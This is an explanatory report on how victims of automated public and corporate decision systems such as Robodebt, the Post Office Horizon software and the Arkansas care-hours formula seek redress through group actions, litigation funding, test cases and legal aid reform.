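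On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published its judgment in the case of the mother who had faced eight years of demands. The state had accepted that it was liable to her, but argued that this did not make it liable to her children, who had already received the statutory payment for children. The court partly agreed, holding that the allowance rules protect the parent who applies, so breaking them is not automatically a wrong against the children.

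But it held the state liable on a different ground. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires the government to consider children's interests in its decisions. These children depended on the family's income, and the state could have foreseen that reclaiming such large sums for so long would leave the family in serious need. By giving this too little weight, the state had breached an unwritten duty of care.

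*Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the ruling is interim and does not yet award any money. The court lacked the information to establish what damage the children had suffered, so it will hold a hearing on the next steps, and it strongly advised the two sides to settle. It also stressed that the case was exceptional and that its reasoning does not apply to every child of a victim. Three MPs put questions to the state secretary about the judgment on 3 December (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

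The two lawsuits by children ended differently within five months. In the Hague case, it was settled that the state had wronged the mother, so the court could move on to the consequences. In the June case, the records undermined the claim that the state had wronged the parent. Other children will therefore first need to find out what is in their parents' files, and then show that the demands were large, long-lasting and harmful enough to resemble the Hague case. They will need a lawyer for this. The lawyers' working group had asked for children to have free legal help, but the government refused, so children have to apply for ordinary legal aid.

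## Can group actions carry the burden for individuals?

The Dutch parents each have to make their own claim, and they wait years for an answer. A group action can spare people much of that work, because one set of lawyers argues the common question once for everybody. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government cancelled the unlawful debts and refunded what it had collected, and a group action has since won two rounds of compensation. But one woman's legal aid case was responsible for much of this result, and about two-thirds of the group never registered for the second payment.

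### How averaging created a debt

Robodebt's averaging went wrong because Australian law based working-age benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office's figures covered a longer period, often a whole year.

A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stop work and claim a benefit for the second half. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400. The student earned nothing while claiming, so A$500 was the correct payment for each of the 13 fortnights. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and applies an income of A$1,000 to every fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been A$200, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$300 a fortnight and a debt of A$3,900.

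The method gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, so the errors fell on people with casual, seasonal or part-time work, who are common among benefit claimants. According to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their later benefits and taking their tax refunds.

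In late 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for benefits policy warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and falsely said that officials would keep assessing income as before.

### Why tribunal rulings changed nothing

Some people challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard benefit appeals, rejected averaging in many cases. The government was able to keep using averaging because each ruling settled only the debt under appeal.

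The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish its decisions, so a claimant in Perth could not learn that someone in Melbourne had already won with the same argument. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its rulings, but let the losses stand. Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for decades, ruled in several 2017 cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not reappoint him when his term ended that year.

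Galanter attributed this advantage to repeat players. The department could accept losing any single debt as long as no ruling applied to the others, and a claimant who had just won had no reason to continue the case.

### Masterton and Amato

Victoria Legal Aid wanted a ruling that would also apply to the others, so it needed a test case, one person's case whose result would decide many more. In February 2019 it sued in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse with a debt of about A$4,000. Within months the government cancelled the debt, which left the court with little to decide.

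In June the lawyers brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. The government had already taken her tax refund to pay a debt of about A$2,750. Officials recalculated this debt too and returned the money, but the case could continue because Amato had also claimed interest. On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring her debt invalid, because an average could not show that she owed anything. The week before, it had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds to everyone affected.

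Two clients with modest debts helped to free hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom never spoke to a lawyer. The group action, which was already under way when ministers promised the refunds, also contributed, as did years of press coverage. But an ordinary private client would probably have stopped when the debt disappeared, while Legal Aid could look for another client, which made it a repeat player as well.

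### The first settlement

The law firm Gordon Legal started the group action on 19 November 2019. The lead claimant was Katherine Prygodicz, whom officials had twice pursued over a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. She and the other claimants wanted their money back and compensation.

The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports the headline value of A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. The compensation came to A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person the government had taken money from. Group members did not have to register to be paid.

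The lawyers had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully. The judge, Bernard Murphy, was not convinced, remarking that between a conspiracy and a stuff-up "one should usually choose a stuff-up". He had not seen all the evidence. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023 and published thousands of papers. Gordon Legal had never received many of them, although it had been suing the government for a year and a half when the first settlement was approved.

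The papers supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires officials to have known that they were acting unlawfully and would probably harm people, or to have been reckless about it. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to reopen the settlement. The government agreed to pay more after mediation in July 2025. People with individual claims could not have uncovered this evidence, and the group action had not uncovered it either.

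### The second settlement

Beach approved the new settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million, on 23 June 2026.

| Item | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for group members | about A$440 million | Compensation pool of A$475 million |
| Litigation funder's commission (under appeal) | A$35 million | Same pool |
| Payments to eight people who represented the group | A$170,000 | Same pool |
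| Legal costs | A$13.5 million | Government, separately |
| Administration | up to A$60 million | Government, separately |

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered and that the affair had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. It therefore includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and A$751 million that it had to repay. Compensation and costs come to about A$660 million.

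Group members can choose a fixed payment. People whose money the government took get A$1,750 without further proof, unless a recalculation showed that they had owed at least as much. The others get A$1,000 if they can show that the false debt cost them money or otherwise harmed them. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

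Individual assessment puts the burden of proof back on individuals. One objector pointed out that many victims could not afford a doctor at the time and so have no records of the harm. Beach expected the administrator, Gordon Legal, to take a sensible view of missing documents. Fixed payments were due to start in October 2026, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individual payments will start only in mid-2028, thirteen years after robodebt began.

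Only 34.4% of the group registered. Beach considered this neither high nor low, and thought many members probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. One objector made the stronger point that people who had received the first payment automatically would not expect to have to register for the second. Late registration ended on 15 May 2026, and those who missed it get nothing.

The agency knew who these people were, but paying them all automatically would have meant smaller payments. Paying A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who lost money could have cost as much as A$667 million, far more than the pool. Registration therefore moves money from people who did not fill in a form to people who did. It may also save the government money, because anything left in the pool goes back to it.

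Compensation can also count as income and reduce the recipient's benefits. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that a bill became law on 18 September 2026 to exclude the Robodebt payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits, and to stop agencies from recovering earlier support out of them. Exempting the payments from income tax needs separate legislation, which the Department of Social Services promises before the end of June 2027 in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income*. Services Australia still asks claimants to report changes in their bank balances, so a large payment that stays in an account could affect a benefit with an assets test.

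### Bates v Post Office

In Britain, the 555 branch managers who sued the Post Office together over its Horizon software had a harder task than the Robodebt claimants, because the Post Office controlled the records that could prove the software unreliable. In 2019 the High Court ruled for them twice, first on their contracts and then on Horizon itself. Between the rulings, the Post Office tried and failed to have the judge removed for bias.

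In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, including costs. About £46 million, or 80%, went to the lawyers, the insurers and the funder, Therium. The claimants received about £12 million, or some £21,000 each. Many had lost their businesses, homes or savings, and some had gone to prison.

The lawsuit was a poor way to compensate the 555 claimants, but it was far more valuable for establishing the facts. From 2020 onwards, the judgment on Horizon helped to overturn convictions, and it made it hard for the government to refuse compensation to thousands of people who had never sued.

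The Post Office opened a scheme for other branch managers in 2020 but excluded the 555 because they had already settled. Those who had taken the risk of suing could end up with less than people who had waited. In 2022 the government promised the 555 a scheme of their own. By June 2025 the schemes had paid out more than £1 billion to about 7,300 people. Claimants can choose a fixed sum or an individual assessment. The fixed sum is usually £75,000, or £600,000 for people who had been convicted.

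Individual assessment has been slow. Alan Bates, who led the group, said in May 2025 that the government had offered him 49.2% of his claim, and he did not settle until November. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, criticised officials for being too adversarial and too slow. It also recommended free legal advice for applicants to the Post Office's own scheme, most of whom had applied without a lawyer, and the government agreed.

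### Harms that differ from person to person

Robodebt suited a group action because the government had applied one wrong rule to everybody and its records showed what each person had paid. Misuse of data seldom leaves a similar record of each person's loss.

Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users in England and Wales, without asking them first. He alleged that in 2011 and 2012 Google had bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's browser to track them for advertising, and suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. In November 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped the case. It held that the law at the time compensated people only for financial loss or distress, not for a breach by itself. Lloyd had also not shown what Google had done with each person's data, and it may have tracked some users heavily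 and others hardly at all.

As a way round this, the court suggested that Lloyd could first have asked for a declaration that Google had broken the law, after which people could have claimed individually. But the first stage would have brought in no money, so funders would have had no reason to pay for it, and few people would have gone on to claim £750 alone. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal stopped a similar claim for 1.6 million patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's DeepMind.

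The US Supreme Court drew a comparable line in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and marked people as possible matches if their first and last names agreed. It wrongly marked all 8,185 people in the group. Only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages in federal court. The other 6,332 had the same false entry in their files, but the court held that it had not harmed them because nobody had seen it.

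These rulings protect companies from enormous bills for breaches that hurt hardly anyone, but they also let a company cause a small harm to millions of people with little risk of having to pay for it. German law is more generous to claimants. In November 2024, in a case about data taken from Facebook, the Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, and suggested that €100 might be suitable compensation. For an individual, that amount is worth claiming only if someone else handles the case.

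### Representative actions in EU law

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person appoint a non-profit organisation, such as noyb, to complain or sue for them. The organisation can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it. Governments may let organisations act without being appointed by anyone, but the article does not extend this to compensation. Where they do, an organisation could get a scoring method stopped on its own initiative, but the rejected applicants would have to appoint it before it could claim money for them.

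The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets government-approved organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers. They can seek compensation, repairs or refunds, as well as an order to stop the illegal practice. The directive covers many EU laws, including the GDPR, and lawmakers have added the AI Act. Consumers usually do not have to pay the costs if the organisation loses. The privacy group noyb gained approval in Austria and Ireland in 2024.

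Each country chooses whether group actions are opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in action covers only people who sign up, so it misses everyone who does not know about it. An opt-out action covers everyone affected unless they leave. The Netherlands uses opt-out for its own residents, while many other countries require people to sign up, at least when the action seeks compensation. Consumers who live outside the country where the action is brought must always opt in. Opt-out suits automated decisions better, because many people never learn that software scored them.

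Opt-out actions also have a drawback, since they bind people who may never have heard of the case. Australia has an opt-out system. In November 2026, a judge there who approved a A$750 million settlement with Toyota criticised attempts to impose contractual duties on class members who had never agreed to them, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Record Toyota settlement comes with fresh warning over class action deeds*. Britain allows opt-out damages actions in competition cases but has no equivalent for data protection.

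The directive covers consumers dealing with businesses, such as a rejected borrower or phone customer, and possibly a tenant with a commercial landlord. It does not cover a parent whose childcare allowance the state has stopped or a person whom police have wrongly arrested, and it usually excludes job applicants. These people depend on whatever group procedure their own country has, even though the best-documented mass errors have occurred in public benefits and policing.

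### Arbitration clauses in America

The United States has the most developed system of group actions, but companies can easily avoid it through their contracts. Many require customers and workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid group claims. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Customers can still seek the $30 individually in arbitration, but hardly any will hire a lawyer to do so.

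Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, because the company usually has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant more than $9 million in fees before any hearings began. Companies have since rewritten many clauses so that such claims proceed in small batches. The tactic also needs a law firm that can find thousands of clients and pay their share of the fees.

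The clauses bind only people who agreed to them, or whom a court treats as having agreed. When a screening company scores a tenant for a landlord, the tenant may have no contract with that company. The clauses are a bigger obstacle for gig workers, bank customers and employees, who deal directly with the organisation that runs the software.

### Are litigation funders worth their share?

If 10,000 customers had each paid the lender's false demand for £1,000, their claims would total £10 million. That could pay for lawyers and experts and still leave the customers most of the money. But somebody has to pay the lawyers for several years first, and in Australia and England somebody must also cover the other side's costs if the case fails. A litigation funder does both in return for a share of the proceeds.

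Beach accepted that if Omni Bridgeway had not funded the second Robodebt claim, no other funder would probably have done so, and group members might have received nothing more. Omni Bridgeway had tried and failed to insure itself against the government's costs in the first stage.

Group actions can collapse without a funder. In *Gunning v State of Queensland (Discontinuance)*, Dowling (2026) allowed a racial discrimination group action to end in September 2026 after its funding had stopped. The lawyers could not keep working for free, and nobody had found a replacement. The judge gave members more time to sue individually, but people who needed a group action are unlikely to be able to sue alone.

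Funders and lawyers can take a very large share of a settlement. In one Australian case about franchisees, group members kept about 44% of the payout after a A$12 million funder commission and other deductions (*Federal Court approves $12m funder commission in franchisee settlement*, Australasian Lawyer, 2026). In *Alford v AMP Superannuation Limited (No 3)* (Moshinsky, 2026), the proposed deductions were about A$60 million from a A$120 million settlement. Legal fees and expenses made up A$43.6 million of those deductions, so a case like this would have been expensive even without a funder.

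The Robodebt dispute shows how hard it is to set a fair fee for a litigation funder. Services Australia's *notice of proposed settlement* (2025) told group members that Omni Bridgeway would ask for 15% of the compensation pool, or A$71.25 million. Its contracts with the lead claimants allowed 20%. By its own figures it had spent about A$6.7 million on legal fees and insurance, so it was asking for more than ten times its outlay. Two independent barristers appointed by the court to test the proposal suggested A$22.7 million, and the government suggested between A$5.9 million and A$35.3 million.

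The funder, Omni Bridgeway, argued that a court should judge the risk as it looked at the start, when nobody knew that the government would settle within a year. The funder had committed to spend more than it eventually did. Beach agreed that hindsight would be unfair, but found that the funder could have withdrawn after the first stage, budgeted at A$2.3 million, and that it had taken on much of the spending after the mediation succeeded. He allowed A$35 million, about five times the outlay and 7.4% of the pool. The funder has appealed (Caulfield, 2026).

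Group members have less at stake in this appeal than one might expect from the sums involved. Those who choose fixed payments will get the same amount either way, and Gordon Legal expected to pay individual claims at close to their full value even with the 15% commission. Unspent money returns to the government, so much of the A$36 million that the judge cut may end up there.

I think funders are worth having when they pay for claims that would not otherwise be brought, as they did in the Post Office case and the second Robodebt claim, provided that a judge can cut their share. But because they choose cases for the money, they have little reason to fund a claim that would correct a formula or cancel debts without producing damages. They did not pay for Masterton, Amato or the first Robodebt settlement.

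### Who is left outside the group?

A settlement has to define its group, and that definition excludes some people who suffered much the same thing. Under Robodebt, people received letters asking them to explain a gap between their records and the tax office's. Those who sent in their payslips, and whose debts officials then calculated from real earnings, have never received compensation. They went through the same fear and paperwork, but their debts were lawful. The judge thought it fair to exclude them, and five people objected.

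Other Australians had unlawful debts that came from a different formula. Before December 2020, the government used income apportionment, which divided the income on a payslip across benefit fortnights when the pay period did not match them. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* calls this method unlawful too, and describes a bill, since passed, to make it lawful retrospectively and set up a separate scheme for the people affected. Unlike a private company, the government could thus use a new law to remove the argument such a group would have relied on.

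People may also opt out of a group action and regret it. In 2021 the court let 680 people who objected to the first settlement opt out and keep their right to sue separately. By 2026, 531 people who had opted out at some point had registered for the new settlement, and the judge let them back in. Very few people can sue alone, so opting out mostly means losing a share of the group's settlement.

The largest category of people left out of group actions is those harmed by an error that affected only them. If software mixed up one claimant's wages with a neighbour's, there may be nobody else with the same complaint, and the amount will be too small to interest a funder. People refused by a model for different reasons are in a similar position, even if the model is poor, because their lawyers would struggle to find a question that one trial could answer for all of them.

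Some people could benefit from a regulator's case instead of a group action. Under a provision of Australian privacy law, people affected by a breach can ask for compensation in proceedings brought by the privacy regulator. Maguire (2026), in *Australia's new privacy-compensation provision reshaping class actions*, reports that a judge and a barrister see this as a more direct route than a group action. The regulator would have to prove the breach, and no funder would need a share of the compensation. But people would still have to know about the case, and the regulator would have to choose to bring it.

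## Which legal aid reforms are proposed, and does legal help change outcomes?

People whose records contain an error that affected nobody else have no group claim to join, so they need individual help. The usual argument for paying for that help is that people with lawyers win more often, but this may be partly because lawyers choose cases they expect to win and people who look for a lawyer may be more determined. NPO Radio 1's *Naar schatting 40% van mensen die naar rechter stapt voor civiele zaak* (2026) reports that an estimated 40% of Dutch people who go to court in a civil case have no lawyer, and warns that people who don't know the rules of a lawsuit lose more easily. This is plausible, but court records alone can't show how many of those who lost would have won with a lawyer.

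### Trials that offered lawyers by lottery

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who is offered a lawyer. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports such a trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent clients. The bureau had more requests for help with unemployment benefit appeals than it could handle. Between 2008 and 2010, claimants who phoned and agreed to take part entered a lottery. The students offered to represent 78 of them and gave the other 129 the phone numbers of other services.

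Of the claimants who got the offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect of the offer on the chance of winning was between minus 6 and plus 9 percentage points. The offer also slowed cases down, from an average of 37 days between the first interview and the decision to 53, so people whom the agency had wrongly refused probably waited longer for their money.

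Representation may still help despite this result. About 39% of the group without an offer probably found a representative elsewhere, while over 90% of the group with an offer had one. The offer therefore raised the share of people with a representative by only about 50 percentage points. If it really raised the chance of winning by 5 points, having a representative raised it by about 10. There were too few cases to draw a firm conclusion about this.

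The callers may also have been unusually capable. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts the success rate of Massachusetts claimants who appealed at 47%. In the trial, among claimants whom the agency had refused, 65% of those who were not offered the students' help won. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that the difference may also have been small because the hearings were easy to manage without a lawyer and many of the disputes were simple. The unexpected result led them to re-examine dozens of earlier American studies, and they trusted only two, both randomised.

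A second trial, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), compared two levels of help for people facing eviction in Massachusetts, mostly tenants accused of not paying rent. Everybody first went to a class or a meeting where staff explained the procedure and helped with forms. A lottery then gave 85 people the offer of their own lawyer for the whole case, which took about 12.4 hours of the lawyer's time. The legal aid office referred the other 99 to a lawyer at the court who helped them negotiate on the day of the hearing, which took about 1.7 hours. The trial found no significant difference in who kept their home, in the money each side paid or in the amount of work for the court. With 184 cases, it could have detected only a large difference.

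The same team ran a companion trial with 129 cases in a Massachusetts District Court, where full service made a large difference. About two-thirds of the tenants offered their own lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, in *Randomized Evaluation*, describe how the two courts worked. In the Housing Court, which handled most cases in the first eviction trial, a specialist employed by the court led a forceful mediation in almost every case and could investigate the facts. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached litigation had a hearing with evidence. In the District Court, mediation was rare and tenants negotiated with the landlord's side in the hallway. The legal aid office there had also sought out and screened tenants individually.

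Full representation may therefore have added little in the Housing Court. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* lists another possibility, that the lawyers there chose a style of litigation that did not serve their clients best. The researchers cited a 1972 experiment in two juvenile courts. In one, offering a lawyer cut the share of young people found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other, where the judge ran informal proceedings and discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights, the offer had no visible effect.

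None of these trials concerned an automated decision. They suggest that lawyers make the most difference when the court does not do their work itself. A benefits judge needs little help to cancel a debt that a payslip disproves, but is unlikely to ask how a formula weighs two medical conditions if nobody at the hearing knows that it does. If so, legal help should make more difference in disputes about software design than in disputes about a wrong fact, but nobody has tested this by assigning legal help at random.

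The trials also cannot show how legal help affects people who would otherwise not challenge a decision, because every participant had already contacted a legal aid office. Greiner and Pattanayak also discuss systemic change among the limits of randomised studies. Such studies compare individual results, so they can miss the effect of a single ruling that changes the result for everybody.

### How legal aid lawyers challenged a formula in Arkansas

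Legal aid lawyers in Arkansas brought about such a change, though it took years. The state pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people live at home instead of in a nursing home. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department used a computerised assessment called ArPath from 2013 to decide who was eligible. In 2016 it merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using the tool to set hours of care as well.

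Nurses had previously used their own judgement, but the software sorted people into groups based on their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, and each group had a fixed number of hours. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, unless they relied on something like a breathing machine. The old limits were 48 hours for the elderly and 56 for younger people. The people who later sued alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

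Legal Aid of Arkansas, a charity that represents people who can't pay, took the cases, and Kevin De Liban led the litigation. One client, Ledgerwood, appealed within the agency, and a hearing officer overturned the cut. This restored Ledgerwood's hours but no one else's. Since 1996, Congress has barred legal aid offices that take federal money from bringing class actions. The lawyers sued in state court in January 2017 on behalf of Ledgerwood and six other named clients.

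De Liban was not a programmer. He and his colleagues had to work out how the software sorted people, partly through depositions, in which witnesses answer a lawyer's questions under oath before trial. They also discovered that the software was mishandling diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that the judge in an earlier federal case ordered the department to repay the $8,007.30 that the depositions had cost. Few people who need help with washing and dressing could have paid that money up front, and they would have lost it if they had lost the case.

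The lawyers stopped the formula by arguing that the department had not given the public proper notice before changing the rules, an argument that did not depend on any of this technical work. In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily protected the seven clients' hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that in May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. About 8,800 people were in the programme.

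Even when a procedural argument succeeds, the agency can correct the procedure and keep the formula. The department obtained an emergency rule through the legislature within days, and Griffen held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the contempt order, but a dissenting judge wrote that the department seemed to have got round the ban by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

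In 2019 the department switched to a new computerised assessment, and the lawyers had to start again. According to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, the department removed a woman named Elder from the programme on the same day it received her appeal. She was one of three clients who had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. In December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour and rejected the officials' claim of immunity (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022)). In 2023 the state settled for $460,000, to compensate the three clients and cover the lawyers' costs, and agreed to improve the programme for everyone in it, by then about 11,000 people (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023)).

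That comes to about $42 for each person in the programme, which the state paid. There is no comparison group, so nobody can prove that the department would have kept the formula without the lawsuits. But the department was defending the formula in court two years after introducing it, and without a lawyer the seven clients would have had only the agency's own appeals. The settlement came seven years after the first cuts.

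### Widening the scope and raising the income limits

The most obvious reform is to extend legal aid to more people and more kinds of problem. In England, MPs on the Justice Committee have criticised the frozen income limits, and advice organisations want legal aid to cover early help with benefits again. Before the 2012 Act, lawyers opened about 103,000 benefits cases a year. If they did so again and each case took ten hours, the work would cost about £72 million a year at £70 an hour, the rate one immigration firm needs to break even. At the flat fee of £208 a case, it would cost about £21 million, but firms would lose money on most cases and many would refuse them.

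The Massachusetts trial is a reason to spend this money carefully. If many people can manage a benefits hearing without a lawyer, providing one at every hearing would add fewer wins than the raw success rates suggest. An hour of early advice might help more, because it could reach people who would otherwise pay a debt they don't owe.

A cheaper option is to correct the income test where it gives absurd results. Since January 2026, a Dutch scheme published in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2026) has let the legal aid board help people whose income is officially too high but whose income and assets have been seized by a creditor. It also covers people who would otherwise have to pay a high contribution. The scheme suits victims of false debts particularly well, since the debt they want to contest may be why they can't pay a lawyer.

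But new rights to legal aid will mostly lengthen the queue unless governments first rebuild the workforce. *Aanbod sociaal advocaten* (2026), by Kenniscentrum Stelsel Gesubsidieerde Rechtsbijstand, a Dutch research centre on the legal aid system, reports over 22% fewer legal aid lawyers than ten years ago. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government said that more lawyers leave the work than enter it because of ageing, a tight labour market, the fees and the work's image. The cabinet plans to invest €22 million in the coming years, which NOvA, the Dutch bar association, has welcomed. Legal aid also shrank in England, where the cuts were much deeper.

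### Paying experts and training lawyers

Some disputes about software need an expert. In the earlier example of a wrong £1,000 debt, eight hours of expert work cost more than the lawyer did at legal aid rates. A fund could pay an expert to examine a system once and share the results with every adviser who has an affected client, which would cost much less per person. If an expert spent 200 hours on a lender's software at £100 an hour, the £20,000 bill would be far too much for one debt but would come to £2 each for 10,000 people with the same debt. The Dutch scheme for parents in the childcare benefits scandal now pays for experts, but separately for each parent's claim.

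The objection to funding experts is that they can examine only what the organisation hands over. The funding therefore needs to come with better rights to evidence. Where lawyers lack those rights, it may pay for little more than an informed guess.

Michele Gilman, a law professor in Baltimore, thinks that many lawyers can do without technical knowledge of their own. Gilman (2020), in *Poverty Lawgorithms*, wrote the first well-known guide to the subject for lawyers who represent poor people. It covers credit reports, child welfare, housing, benefits, schools, work and immigration. Gilman compares the task with cases about lead paint, for which housing lawyers learn enough about health and building repairs to question a specialist. She advises lawyers to:

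- look for automated decisions in every type of case,
- remember that people choose a system's data and goals and can make mistakes at every stage,
- expect judges to trust a computer's output too readily,
- expect the other side to claim that the software is a trade secret, and know that courts in Idaho and Texas have put a person's right to a fair procedure first.

When Gilman wrote the guide, many lawyers did not know that software affected their clients. In an informal national survey of legal services staff, nobody thought that agencies used automated systems "very frequently" in benefits applications, and 45% weren't sure whether their clients had faced automated decisions. Gilman puts the rate in benefits systems at close to 100%, since every state uses software to determine eligibility. The survey was small and dates from 2020, and lawyers have probably learned a good deal since.

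De Liban has since founded TechTonic Justice, which helps low-income people and their advocates deal with AI. Its report *Inescapable AI* estimates that essentially all 92 million low-income Americans have some basic part of their lives decided by AI. The estimate includes 73 million people in Medicaid, 42 million who get help to buy food, and 39.8 million whose landlords use background screening. It uses a broad definition of AI and counts everyone such a system could affect. It therefore supports training every poverty lawyer rather than just a few specialists, but it does not show how many people received a wrong decision.

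Training is cheap, since two days of a lawyer's time cost about £980 at the break-even rate, or about £1 million for 1,000 lawyers. Nobody seems to have measured whether trained lawyers win more cases or spot more errors. In England the benefit would also be limited, because the legal aid scheme does not cover most of the disputes a trained lawyer would learn to recognise. De Liban said on the podcast Talk Justice (2025) that current legal, market and political pressures are too weak to deter harmful uses of AI, and that whoever sells or uses a system should have to prove that its use is justified.

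### Funds for test cases

Legal aid bodies have already paid for test cases from their ordinary budgets, as Victoria Legal Aid did over Robodebt. A dedicated fund would let them plan ahead, choose the client with the clearest facts and continue the case even after the agency has conceded that client's whole claim.

Arkansas and Robodebt show that an agency can frustrate such a fund by cancelling the client's debt to end the case, or by changing the rule afterwards. The client's interests can also conflict with the fund's. A disabled person who is offered her care hours back has good reason to accept, and her lawyer must not talk her out of it to keep the test case going. Victoria Legal Aid avoided the problem by bringing a second case, which requires more clients and enough money to lose the first one. A fund that pays only for cases it is likely to win would defeat its purpose, since test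 cases are meant to settle open questions.

### Counting a case's value to other people

Mr. Online's *Investeren in rechtsbijstand loont, kijk daarbij wel naar belang van een zaak* (2026) reports that some Dutch researchers want officials to give more weight to the importance of a case when deciding whether to grant subsidised legal aid, because one ruling can benefit the whole of society. The researchers expect this aid, with enough investment, to give people on low incomes access to the law, and don't expect the market to do so.

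This could make a large difference under the English merits test, which often asks whether a reasonable person would pay for the case. Suppose a claimant has a 45% chance of cancelling a false debt of £1,000. The expected gain is £450, but the case costs £1,580 at legal aid rates, so a reasonable person would not pay. If 10,000 people have the same debt and the ruling would cancel them all, the expected gain rises to £4.5 million. England already makes an exception to its usual required odds of success for cases of significant public interest, so the Dutch idea would extend an existing principle.

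The difficulty is that an applicant for legal aid usually doesn't know the figure of 10,000, at least until the case is under way. The organisation that runs the software has it, so officials could ask the organisation or grant a small sum for a lawyer to find out.

Giving more weight to a case's wider importance could also harm some applicants if the budget stays the same. Each extra grant for a case with wide effects would leave less for people whose cases affect only them, such as someone whose wages a computer has confused with a neighbour's. Group actions also leave these people out. The idea is therefore better suited to spending additional money than to sharing out the existing budget.

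### Software that helps people complain

Software could help some of the people lawyers can't reach. The most detailed account of such tools comes from Australia, where someone with a complaint about a public body or a company has to choose among nearly 300 official complaint bodies. The National Justice Project, a legal charity, runs a website called Hear Me Out, where users describe what happened in plain language. The software searches a collection of legal information, suggests which body to approach, and helps draft the complaint. The website opened in New South Wales in March 2025 and in Victoria that November.

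The charity turned to generative AI because of problems with its earlier attempts, in which law students tried to write chatbots that asked fixed questions. Disability discrimination law alone needed 268 questions, and people did not describe their experiences in the order the questions assumed.

Newhouse, Ramesh and de Silva (2026) report in *'The Moving Frontier'* that Hear Me Out helped with more than 400 complaints in a six-month pilot. Between March and September 2026 the site had 20,874 visitors, and monthly "conversions" rose from 227 to 1,351, although they don't define a conversion. They also write that about one in four visitors returns each week, as evidence of repeated use. This is hard to reconcile with their total of 24,895 visits, which is only about 1.2 per visitor in six months.

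All three work for the charity, and they report figures on use but not how many complaints people sent, how many succeeded, or whether the software named the right body. The site tells users not to enter personal details and keeps no identifiable information, which protects people who fear retaliation but makes it hard to follow up a complaint. The charity sees a need for human help and plans to add a route to a clinic. It cites an Australian study in which people who used self-help material for a legal problem also used a formal legal adviser in 63.8% of cases.

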